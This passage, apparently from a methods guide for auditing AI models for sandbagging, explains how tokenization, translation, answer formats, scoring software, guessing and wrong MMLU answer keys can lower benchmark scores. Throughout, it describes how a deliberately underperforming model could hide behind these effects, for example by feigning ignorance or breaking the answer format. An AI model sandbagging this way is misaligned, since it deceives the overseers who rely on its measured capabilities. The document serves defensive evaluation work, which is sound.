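DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so their tokenizer can't explain why R1's gap is a third smaller than V3's. Reasoning may well narrow the gap, but R1's is only slightly smaller than those of Claude and GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning.

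Differences between subjects also suggest that something other than token splitting matters. Llama 3.1 405B lost 56.5 points on microeconomics but only 16.1 on elementary mathematics. Lundin and colleagues calculated one fertility value per language for each model, so the values are the same for both subjects and can't explain this difference. A more likely explanation is that arithmetic needs fewer facts and less specialised vocabulary than economics.

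Lundin and colleagues point out that high fertility and scarce training data go together, and that their study doesn't separate the two. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for frequent combinations of letters, so a language that is rare in the training text gets few tokens of its own. The model also has less text from which to learn the language and the facts written in it. Ukrainian, for example, has an average fertility of 2.66, compared with 2.28 for Czech, which has similarly complex grammar. Ovcharov attributes the difference partly to a shortage of Ukrainian training data.

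To find the effect of tokenization alone, researchers have to change the tokenizer and keep the training data the same. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane et al., 2026) reviews several such experiments and describes the results as inconsistent. In one, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) did not always predict how well a model did. In another, models whose tokenizers produced fewer tokens tended to do better, especially if the model was small or the task involved writing text. In a third, a tokenizer designed to produce as few tokens as possible did not lead to better models.

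Meister and colleagues kept a model's vocabulary but split words in ways that better matched their parts in each language. They fine-tuned two small models with the old and the new splits and tested whether the models could recognise grammatical sentences. Accuracy differed clearly in only one of nine comparisons. Grammar is a different skill from recalling facts, and both models had about a billion parameters or fewer, but the result gives no reason to expect a large effect from splitting alone.

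For a benchmark in English, the differences in average fertility are too small to matter much. Nayeem and colleagues measured a total range of 0.05 tokens per word for English, which would lower the score by less than one point even at the steepest significant slope in the Token Tax study. Specialised texts can differ more. With the tokenizer of Llama 4 Maverick, Ovcharov measured 2.16 tokens per word for Ukrainian news and 2.52 for Ukrainian Wikipedia. At the same slope, that difference would lower the score by almost seven points, but this estimate is probably too high because the slope also reflects scarce training data.

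### Facts learned in another language

Even with a perfect tokenizer, a model might fail to use a fact because it learned the fact in a different language from the question's. Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in one language but had no equivalent in 11 others. They wrote questions in the original language and translated them into the other 11. A model that knew such a fact had probably learned it in the original language, so it would have to transfer that knowledge to answer in another. The eight models they tested, including the best ones, struggled to do this even with facts they could recall in the original language.

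This affects how an auditor should count documents. Suppose that 1,000 English documents and 9,000 Chinese documents contain the facts in a topic, and that the benchmark is in English. A count pooled over both languages gives 10,000, while an English-only count gives 1,000. If a Chinese document is worth a fraction *t* of an English one for answering in English, the count the auditor needs is

effective count = English documents + t × Chinese documents

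With a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in documents, and a curve fitted to topics that have only English documents, an honest model would have these residuals:

| t | Effective count | Residual with pooled count | Residual with English-only count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | −10.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | −7.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | −2.6 | +7.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | +10.0 |

The pooled count makes the model appear to underperform whenever some knowledge fails to transfer. The English-only count has the opposite effect and could hide sandbagging. If half the value of the Chinese documents transferred, the model could deliberately score seven points lower and still be almost exactly on the curve.

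Auditors can estimate *t* by testing facts that are common in one language and rare in another, as Goldman and colleagues did, but the value may differ between pairs of languages. Counting documents is still worthwhile for models that learn from several languages. For an OLMo model trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it, across all tested languages combined. There can still be many exceptions, because the correlation describes the probability of recall at a given frequency, not whether the model recalls a particular fact.

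The script of a question can matter as well as its language. Many people write Nepali in Latin letters instead of its own script. Pant and colleagues cite a study of medical messages in six Indian languages in which models scored 5 to 12 points lower on text in Latin letters. Such text has no standard spelling, and some ways of writing it spell different words the same way. In the simplified scheme that Pant and colleagues used, the words for "also" and "water" both become "pani". A search for one spelling will also miss many documents, so the document count may be wrong too.

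### Translated questions

A translation error can change the meaning of a question. The dataset that Pant and colleagues used contains instructions that were machine-translated from English to Nepali and back. One instruction originally asked why chloroplasts are found in plant cells and not in animal cells, but the version in the dataset asks why they are found in plant cells and animal cells. A model that knows biology might point out the mistake, and a scorer using the original answer could then mark the response wrong.

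If translation spoiled five of the 100 items in a topic, a model that would otherwise get everything right could lose up to five points. Translation errors are more likely in specialised topics, because a translator may not know the established term for a protein or a piece of laboratory equipment. A bilingual specialist can check the items against the originals. Translating them back by machine is cheaper, but it can introduce new errors, as the chloroplast example shows.

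Even an accurate translation can contain questions that suit the culture of the original. A question about school districts in the United States makes sense in Swahili, but few Swahili texts discuss the subject, so a model answering in Swahili has to use knowledge it learned mostly in English. Such questions are likely to be more common in law and history than in arithmetic. An auditor comparing topics in a translated benchmark should mark these questions and calculate the residual with and without them.

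### Testing for these causes

To test whether the language of the questions causes a shortfall, the auditor can ask the same questions in another language. Suppose a model scores 48% on virology in English, 17 points below the prediction. On the other topics, it averages 65% in English and 60% in French. If language has nothing to do with the shortfall, the model's virology score should also drop by about five points in French, to 43%. A French score of 58% would mean that the model can answer at least some of the questions it missed in English.

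The higher French score could be innocent if the model learned those facts from French documents. The auditor can check this by counting documents in each language. If French texts on these viruses are no more common than French texts on the other topics, that explanation becomes unlikely, and it is more plausible that the model held back in English. But a score of 43% in French doesn't show that the model is honest, because it could be holding back in both languages.

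The translator can usually leave people's names unchanged. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions that mention a person in the context, and replacing invented names with real ones from different languages had no consistent effect on the answers.

If the auditor suspects that a name is causing the low score, replacing it with a synonym may help. In an example from Pawar and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered wrongly when the second sentence was "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand", but correctly when "hide" replaced "bury". The model's tokenizer splits "bury" in two. In a virology topic, the auditor could replace "varicella" with "chickenpox", or give a molecule's name instead of its SMILES string.

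A synonym may also be more common in the model's training data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between how often one name for something appears and how often the thing appears under all its names. Kandpal and colleagues counted appearances under all names, so their method gives "varicella" and "chickenpox" the same count even if one name is far more common in the training data. To isolate the effect of splitting, the auditor needs two names that are about equally common but have different numbers of tokens.

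An auditor with access to the model's weights can test the effect of splitting without using synonyms. Meister and colleagues note that different sequences of tokens can represent the same text. The auditor could take questions from other topics in which the key names are single tokens, and feed those names to the model in several pieces. If this lowers the score by three points, splitting is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 17. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the model was rarely given these names in pieces during training, whereas it learned the rare names in the same form it receives them in now.

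Changing the name can also change whether a model recognises a sensitive subject. A model that holds back when it sees "varicella-zoster virus" might answer honestly when given an obscure synonym, so a higher score would not prove that tokenization caused the low one. The auditor should therefore make the same kind of change in harmless topics. If replacing split names with whole ones raises the score by two points in botany and 15 in virology, splitting alone is unlikely to explain the virology gain.

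The auditor can also leave the questions unchanged and compare items that have similar document counts but different fertility, much as Nayeem and Rafiei did with first names. Each item with a heavily split name is paired with an item from another topic that has a single-token name and requires the same number of steps. Here too, the auditor should leave the suspect topic out of the comparison. If the model gets about 60% of the items right, the auditor needs roughly 770 pairs to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2.5 points, which is just enough to detect an effect as small as five points.

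Reference models help only if the auditor accounts for their tokenizers. Of the first names that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, 23,095 were single tokens in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 were single tokens in all of them. Similarly, a virus name could be a single token for every reference model but several tokens for the audited one. The expected score from the reference models would then be too high, and the effect of splitting would look like a weakness specific to the audited model. At least some of the reference models should therefore use the audited model's tokenizer, or one that splits the topic's names similarly.

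## Answer formats and scoring

A model can answer a question correctly and still get no credit, because software usually does the marking. Suppose a virology topic contains this item: "Which family does the virus that causes chickenpox belong to? A. Poxviridae, B. Paramyxoviridae, C. Herpesviridae, D. Picornaviridae." The correct answer is C. To earn the point, the model has to write that answer in the format the prompt requires. The scoring software then has to find the answer in the output, a step called *answer extraction*, and compare it with the key. A failure at any of these stages can lower the topic's score.

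### Formats that disturb the reasoning

Many tests require answers in a format that software can read, such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. The model then has to get the brackets, quotation marks and field names right while it works out the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this can be a large part of the work for a small model, which has to fit its intermediate results into fields designed for software. The model may then give a wrong answer in valid JSON, which gives the scorer no sign of a problem.

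Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured how much a JSON answer format lowered scores on 100 difficult competition math problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of them when it was simply told to think step by step, but only 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the final answer. When asked for the same content in ordinary prose, it solved 80.7%, so the longer instructions account for only a small part of the loss.

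Most of the loss came from a limit on the length of the output:

| Format | Limit in tokens | Outputs that hit the limit | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Fan reports no extraction failures, but an output could be scored without containing a final answer, because the scoring software took the last number in the output when it couldn't read the answer field. If the output stopped halfway through a calculation, that number was probably an intermediate result. Of the 49 outputs that hit the lowest limit, 45 counted as wrong.

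GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit, and quadrupling the limit barely helped. The format seems to have interfered with its reasoning. A very short format can also lower scores. GPT-4o scored about 56% in free text but 17% when the JSON had only an answer field, because it had no room to reason. Adding a reasoning field raised its score to 59%.

The same answer format can raise a model's score on one topic and lower it on another. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the long JSON form raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that the form encouraged the model to examine the legal options one by one but interfered with derivations in physics. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single run with 100 questions per subject. Still, a benchmark that uses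 one format throughout could produce an unexpectedly low score on a single topic in this way.

Some software uses *constrained decoding*, which enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% without raising accuracy. The scorer also searched invalid outputs for answers, so most of the lost points came from worse reasoning rather than formatting errors.

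*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to enforcement. It reports that constrained decoding consistently outperforms unconstrained decoding when the prompt asks for the same format that the software enforces. But it agrees that models can reason less well inside JSON than in free text. An auditor can avoid the problem by letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer. When Lee and colleagues did this, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

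### Whether newer models still have this problem

Newer models follow formats better, so format may affect their scores less. Lee and colleagues found some support for this. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But all six models with public weights lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average.

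However, Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used a simpler format, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Haiku also did well in Fan's test when the format was similarly simple, scoring 90.3%. A model can therefore do well with a short format and still fail with a long one and a tight token limit.

Newer models can also have trouble with formats they rarely use. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in mathematics when software forced it to write XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues think the model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

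Requiring JSON appears to lower stronger models' scores only slightly. In Fan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap narrowed to 2.3 points when the model could reason at length before answering. The long JSON form did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's score at first, and the model scored 93% in one experiment, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes this drop to changes on the provider's servers, since Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. But if a server change lowers the score only with the long form, anyone testing the model that day would still see an effect of the format. Both papers predate the strongest current models, so an auditor would have to test those directly.

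A model can fill in every field correctly and still lose the point because it wrote a synonym that the scoring software doesn't recognise.

### Finding the answer in the output

Scoring software often searches the output for a fixed pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. If the model writes "It's a herpesvirus, so I'd choose option C", the software finds no match and marks the item wrong. With a looser pattern that accepts any capital letter from A to D, the software might record the first word of "A herpesvirus causes chickenpox" as the model's choice.

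The model may also write "The answer is B, Herpesviridae", giving the right family but the wrong letter. Software that checks only the letter gives no credit. An auditor who wants to know what the model knows about viruses should probably count this answer as correct, and should set that rule before looking at the outputs.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several extraction methods with human readings of outputs from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Fixed patterns missed more answers in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Outputs without a valid answer included refusals, responses that had reached the token limit, and responses whose answer letter did not match the answer text. Larger models probably have fewer such failures. The subjects differ because answers that involve a formula tend to come at the end of a long derivation,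 where they are more likely to hit the limit or appear in an unexpected form.

Some software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest, without reading any text the model writes. This always yields an answer, even if the model is almost certain to begin with "The" and the four letters have only tiny probabilities.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the software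 still turned their probabilities into a forecast.

On a larger set of questions, three Qwen3 models did no better than chance at forecasting which ones a reader would get right. In random pairs of one question answered correctly and one answered incorrectly, the forecast was higher for the correctly answered question 49% of the time. This rose to 62% when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The added words changed where the software read the probabilities, not the models' ability.

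An auditor who can see the probabilities can check for this by adding up those of the permitted answers. If the total is usually below one half, the model is usually more likely to write something else. A low total is a reason to look at what the model would actually write, but it doesn't prove that the scores are worthless. Guo and colleagues also found a case in which comparing two very improbable answers still gave useful results. They cite an earlier study which found that the handling of a single space could change accuracy by up to 11%.

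### Comparing the answer with the key

The simplest way to compare an answer with the key is *exact matching*, which gives credit only if the two strings of characters are identical. It works for option letters but often fails for open questions. If the key for the chickenpox question is "Herpesviridae", exact matching rejects "herpesviruses" and "Orthoherpesviridae", the family's newer official name. It also rejects "500 µg" for "0.5 mg", and "Section 1983 of Title 42" for "42 U.S.C. § 1983".

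These failures are most common in topics where the same answer can be written in many ways. Chemistry has several names for each compound, and law has several ways to cite each statute. A history topic whose answers are mostly years will lose almost no points. Software can recognise many equivalent formulas, but Lee and colleagues found that theirs still missed correct mathematical answers inside the markup of other formats. As a result, those formats seemed to hurt performance more than they did, until the researchers used a language model to compare the answers.

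In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question, its answer key and a response, and asked whether the response matched the key. On difficult mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with a rule-based check was 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, recent grading models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other.

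A grading model can still be too strict on a particular topic. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, two of the researchers checked a language model's grades for GPT-4o's answers. By their judgment, the grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the grader's marks but 72.0% with theirs. The grader sometimes rejected answers that were correct but less specific than the answer key. Because it agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of answers, an auditor could easily have trusted it and reported a score about ten points too low.

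### Predictions from open questions

A multiple-choice test also complicates the prediction. The frequency curves of Kandpal and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues come from open questions, where a model that knows nothing scores close to zero. On a four-option test, the same model would score about 25% by guessing.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the items and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. Its expected score is

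expected score = k + (1 − k)/m

If the model knows 40% of the items and each has four options, it should score 0.4 + 0.6/4, or 55%. The number of options makes a considerable difference, although, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it doesn't change what skills the task demands:

| Items known | Open questions | Ten options | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 55% |
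| 60% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 85% |

An auditor who applies a curve from open questions to the four-option test would expect 40% and observe 55%. The extra 15 points can hide sandbagging, because if the model answered as though it knew only 20% of the items, it would score 40% and match the prediction. The opposite error occurs if the curve comes from four-option topics and the suspect topic has ten options. An honest model that knows 40% of the items would fall nine points short of the prediction.

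Fitting a separate constant for the audited model doesn't remove the mismatch, because guessing helps less on topics the model knows well. For the four-option column, the average gain from guessing is 12.5 points. After subtracting that from every score, the auditor would find a surplus of 7.5 points on the least familiar topic and a shortfall of 7.5 on the most familiar. It is better to convert each score back into a share of known items:

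k = (m · score − 1)/(m − 1)

A score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3, or 40%, after correction for guessing. The correction also increases the standard error by a third, so the auditor needs more items to detect the same difference in knowledge.

Real models don't guess evenly, because the options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It got 39% right on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. If the model in the earlier example got 39% of the unknown items right, it would score 63% instead of 55%. That is probably too high for a model without such training, since Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* examines the same weakness, in which the options influence a model's decision more than its understanding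 of the question does.

The GPQA Diamond results also suggest that the formula's predictions are too low. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options and graded the free answers, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%. For a model that knows 60% of the items, the formula predicts a score of 70% with four options, but a fall of at least a fifth would mean the score with options was 75% or more. The researchers used only questions with one clear answer without the options, so the gap could differ on the full test. Where possible, the auditor should fit the curve to topics with the same kind of question and the same number of options as the suspect topic.

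### The order of the options

A model that can't answer a question may favor one answer position instead of guessing evenly. In earlier work that Guo and colleagues describe, GPT-3 gave option A the highest probability for both orderings of the same list. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that picks A whenever it can't answer still gets a quarter of those items right. But if A is correct for only 10% of those items, a model that can answer 40% of the questions will score 46% instead of 55%.

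Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built a statistical model that estimates position preference separately from ability. It uses which options 189 language models chose on 31,554 items, not just whether they were right. It predicted held-out answers better than item response models that use only right and wrong. Some of this improvement may come from other effects it includes, such as language models' tendency to fall back on particular answers when an item is too hard for them.

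The auditor can remove the effect without a statistical model by asking each four-option question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. The model that always picks A when unsure will then get one of the four versions right for each question it doesn't know, and its average score will be 55%. A preference for one position doesn't by itself indicate sandbagging, since honest models show such preferences too, although instructed underperformance can also produce position patterns.

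### Refusals and missing answers

Some outputs contain no answer to extract. In Smith and colleagues' data, GPT-5 Nano refused to list references on biometric voter registration, and DeepSeek-V3 returned nothing on school dropout. The researchers excluded both cases and analyzed the other 910 combinations of model and topic. Each model received only one prompt per topic, so scoring a refusal as zero would have made the shortfall equal to the entire predicted score. On a topic with 100 items, one refusal would lower the score by at most one point.

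Refusals can be common on the topics that worry an auditor most, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to block them. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 15 of 100 virology items, and the model gets 51 of the other 85 right. Its score is 51% if blocked items count as errors and 60% if they are excluded. If the model had answered all 100 items, it could have scored anywhere from 51% to 66%.

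Leaving out the blocked items is fair only if the auditor leaves them out of the prediction too. A filter probably blocks the most detailed questions, which may also be the hardest, so the remaining 85 items could be easier than the full set. Fan dealt with a similar problem in one analysis, where 14 model-item pairs had a blocked output, a server error or no extractable answer in at least one format. Fan removed the results in both formats for each pair, so that the two formats were compared on the same items.

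A refusal may be as deliberate as a wrong answer, but anyone who reads the output can see that the model declined to answer and that its ability remains unmeasured. A sandbagging model hides that it is holding back by presenting a wrong answer as its best attempt. For example, "I won't answer questions about this virus" is a refusal, but "I don't know" is sandbagging if the model knows the answer and is trying to lower its score.

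Open refusals are also no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because a user might find a way around them. The auditor should therefore record them as missing answers and report their number. An empty output is harder to interpret because it may come from a server error or from a model that used all its tokens on hidden reasoning, so the auditor should repeat the request with a higher token limit.

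### Reading the failed outputs

The most direct check for scoring problems is to read a random sample of the outputs the software marked wrong and score them again by hand. Suppose a virology topic has 200 items, the curve predicts 65%, and the software credits 96 answers, or 48%. The auditor reads all 104 outputs marked wrong and finds that 24 are correct. In 11 of them the letter appeared in an unexpected phrase, in eight the model used a synonym, and in five it named the right virus next to the wrong letter. The corrected score is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The remaining gap of five points is less than one and a half standard errors, so luck could explain it.

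Reading a random half of the failures would have been enough to find the problem. If 12 of 52 turned out to be correct, the auditor would estimate 24 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 16 points for the gain. Choosing outputs that look promising instead of sampling at random would make the estimate too high.

The auditor should also read some of the outputs that the software marked right. If four of the 96 credited answers were wrong, the corrected score would be 58%, not 60%. The auditor should check the other topics the same way, because the prediction for virology depends on their scores. If rescoring raised them by four points on average, the prediction would rise to about 69%, and the shortfall would be nine points instead of five.

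The people who rescore the answers should agree on rules in advance and shouldn't know which topic is under suspicion. For example, they might decide that an output listing three virus families gets no credit even if one is right. Chandak and colleagues warn that a model could get credit from a grading model by giving vague or multiple answers, and a person in a hurry could accept such answers too. With clear rules, a language model can rescore the rest of the outputs once the auditor has compared its grades with human ones on the suspect topic.

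Rescoring can't recover an answer that the model never reached. The auditor has to run the items again, with a higher token limit if outputs hit the limit, or with free-text answers if the format disturbs the reasoning. The auditor should apply both changes to every topic to see whether virology gains more than the others.

A sandbagging model could break the format on purpose to lower its score. Rescoring recovers those points too, because a correct answer in the output shows that the model had the knowledge. To investigate why the model broke the format, the auditor can check whether it follows the same format on other topics with similarly long names and formulas, and whether reference models make the same formatting errors in virology.

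## Wrong answer keys

Careful marking recovers lost points only if the answer key is right. Suppose the key to the chickenpox question wrongly gives A, Poxviridae, the family that includes smallpox. A model that correctly answers C, Herpesviridae, gets no credit even if the software reads its answer accurately.

An item is *faulty* if its key is wrong or if it has no single correct answer. A topic's score is then a weighted average of two accuracies, one on the sound items and one on the faulty ones:

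score = (1 − e) · a + e · r

If 10 of 100 items are faulty because their answer keys are wrong, a model that gets 80% of the sound items right and agrees with 20% of the faulty keys gets 72 + 2 items marked correct, a score of 74%. Without the faulty items it would score 80%. The loss is *e* · (*a* − *r*), where *e* is the share of faulty items, *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *r* is how often it agrees with the key on the faulty ones. In this example, the loss is 0.1 × 0.6, or six points.

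Strong models lose the most. On a four-option item with a wrong key, a model agrees with the key only if it makes a mistake and happens to pick that option. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, r is (1 − a)/3. The table shows what happens on a topic where 33% of the keys are wrong:

| Accuracy on sound items | Agreement with wrong keys | Score | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
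| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 17% | 39% | 11 |
| 70% | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 93% | 2% | 63% | 30 |

Wrong answer keys don't lower the score of a model that only guesses, because its guesses match a wrong key as often as a right one. Weak reference models may therefore show no shortfall on a topic where a strong audited model loses 30 points. On the items with wrong keys, the strong model also scores far below the 25% expected from guessing, as it would if it were deliberately avoiding the right answer.

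### Errors in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 randomly chosen items from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Fourteen reviewers searched for each item's original source, compared the answers, and consulted textbooks or official websites if they couldn't find the source. The researchers published the results as a dataset called MMLU-Redux, which sorts the errors into five types:

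| Type of error | Example | Virology | MMLU (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear question | It refers to an earlier question that isn't there | 14% | 2.5% |
| Unclear options | One option has been split into two | 2% | 0.4% |
| No correct answer | The source had five options, and the one left out was correct | 4% | 0.6% |
| Several correct answers | Two options mean the same thing | 4% | 1.5% |
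| Wrong key | The source gives B, the key gives C | 33% | 1.4% |
| All errors | | 57% | 6.5% |

Virology was by far the worst subject. Nine others, including medical genetics, had no errors in the sample. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to easy questions, such as one about the description of a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when the questions were copied from a textbook's website. The 57% is approximate because the reviewers sometimes disagreed. Their agreement on whether a virology item was faulty, corrected for chance, was 0.67, compared with a perfect 1.0 for formal logic.

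The researchers compared models' scores on all the items with their scores on the sound ones. The scores on all the items came from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in a standard way. HELM uses every item in MMLU's test set, shows the model five solved examples, and requires a single letter as the answer (Mai and Liang, 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*).

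| Model | All virology items | Sound items only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 88% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% | 86% |

An auditor could easily have misread the first column. Mai and Liang report that Claude 3 Opus averaged 84.6% across MMLU, so its virology score was 27 points below its average, on a subject where a model might have a reason to hold back. On the sound items it scored 88%, slightly above that average. The other models in the study showed the same pattern, and all ten scored between 55% and 60% on the full set and between 86% and 93% on the sound items. An auditor who compared Claude with reference models would have seen that the problem wasn't specific to Claude.

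The error types can account for nearly the whole loss. Llama 3.1 405B got 40 of the 43 sound items right. Suppose it found the intended answer to unclear items just as often, picked the keyed option half the time when two options were correct and a quarter of the time when none was, and matched wrong keys 2% of the time, as in the first table. It would then match the key on about 19 of the 57 faulty items and score 59%, close to its actual score of 57%.

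With only 43 sound items, the scores on them are imprecise. The 95% interval for Llama 3.1 405B's score runs from about 81% to 98%, which still leaves a gain of at least 24 points. The changes in ranking that Gema and colleagues emphasise are less reliable. Llama rose from 16th place to first in virology, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it answered only one more sound item correctly than Claude did.

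These models date from 2023 and 2024. Better knowledge of virology can't raise newer models' scores much on the original virology items. A model that answered every sound item correctly and matched the faulty keys as often as Llama did would score about 60%.

How many points a model loses depends on the kind of fault as well as the share of faulty items. In logical fallacies, 26% of the sampled items are faulty, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on all the items and 96% on the sound ones. Many of the faulty items had lost their instructions. One of them reads, in full, "All things that are spoiled are inedible. Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." There is no question, but a model can tell from the options that it should name the fallacy. College chemistry has almost the same share of faulty items, 25%, but most of them have wrong keys. Claude scored 59% on all the items there and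 73% on the sound ones.

### What label errors can't explain

The formula also gives a limit. The most damaging case is r = 0, when the model never agrees with a faulty key. Its score is then (1 − e) · a, so the share of faulty items must be at least

e = 1 − score/a

for label errors to explain the whole shortfall. An auditor who expects 65% on sound items and observes 48% needs at least 26% of the items to be faulty. If a check of the benchmark finds 5%, label errors can explain at most 0.05 × 65, or about three points, and the auditor has to look for another cause.

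Gema and colleagues report two results that exceed this limit. In human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all the items and 94% on the sound ones. Faulty items could produce that difference only if they made up at least 61% of the subject, but the reviewers found only 17 among the 100 they checked. Even if the other 31 items were all faulty, the faulty share would be 37%, and Gemini would still have scored about 60%.

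GPT-4's score shows an even stranger change, from 91% on all the items to 43% on the sound ones. Removing faulty items can lower a score if the model's answers matched their keys, but for a drop this large, at least 84% of the items would have to be faulty.

The choice of items can't fully explain the difference between the scores. Gemini's 94% on the 83 sound items means 78 right answers, but its 37% on all 131 items means only 48 or 49. Since the 83 items are among the 131, a single set of marked answers can't produce both scores. Either the scores come from different test runs, or one leaves out answers that the other counts as wrong. GPT-4's scores conflict in the same way, with 47 mistakes on the sound items but only 12 on the full set.

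The problem isn't limited to human sexuality. The reviewers checked all 100 college chemistry items, and GPT-4 Turbo got 57 of the 75 sound ones right but only 53 of the full 100. The paper attributes its model answers to a version of HELM released on 15 May 2024, but they can't all have come from it, because the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version in the comparison is dated 20 June. Ordinary differences between test setups are much smaller than Gemini's 57 points. Mai and Liang's MMLU averages differed from those published by developers by at most 5.0 points, although single subjects can vary more.

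Blocked answers are one possible cause of Gemini's low score. A provider's content filter might block questions about sex, and the software might then count each missing answer as wrong. Blocked items also score zero, so by the same formula the filter would have had to block about 80 of the 131 items. HELM may have had this problem with Gemini, since a folder for HELM results on the Stanford NLP server is named "gemini-content-blocking" and concerns a preview version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the folder is empty and belongs to a mathematics test, so this explanation remains a guess.

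Ten models from several developers all gained between 26 and 36 points on virology, so the result doesn't depend on any one suspicious run. The number of faulty items is also large enough to explain the gains. Still, an auditor who repeats the comparison should calculate both scores from the same saved outputs.

### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Checking thousands of items by hand is slow, and the language models of 2024 were poor at doing it directly. The highest recall that Gema and colleagues report came from Claude 3 Opus using a search engine. It found 84% of the faulty items but raised so many false alarms that its overall detection score (F1) was 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

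*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers from many models to find wrong keys. On a hard item with a correct key, weak models mostly fail and strong models succeed. If the key is wrong, stronger models agree with it less often than weaker ones do, because they are more likely to find the real answer.

They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. The models were released between 2023 and 2026. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The other four contain prompts with two or more responses, one of which is marked as best in the answer key. The researchers left out models whose answers were too similar to another model's, because near-copies would count the same opinion twice.

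They also removed 137 items with tied or invalid majority answers and 1,685 on which every model that writes text gave the same answer, because an item that doesn't separate the models can't be fitted to a curve. Most of the unanimous items had correct keys, but on 27 all the models disagreed with the key. The researchers read these 27 individually and judged that 22 had wrong keys and the other five were a matter of taste.

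For the remaining 19,164 items, Land and Bikel used an item response model with four parameters per item:

P(agrees with key) = floor + (ceiling − floor) · σ(slope · (ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty work as in the one-parameter model, and the slope sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor allows for guessing. The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model's answer matches the key, which should be close to 1 on a sound item.

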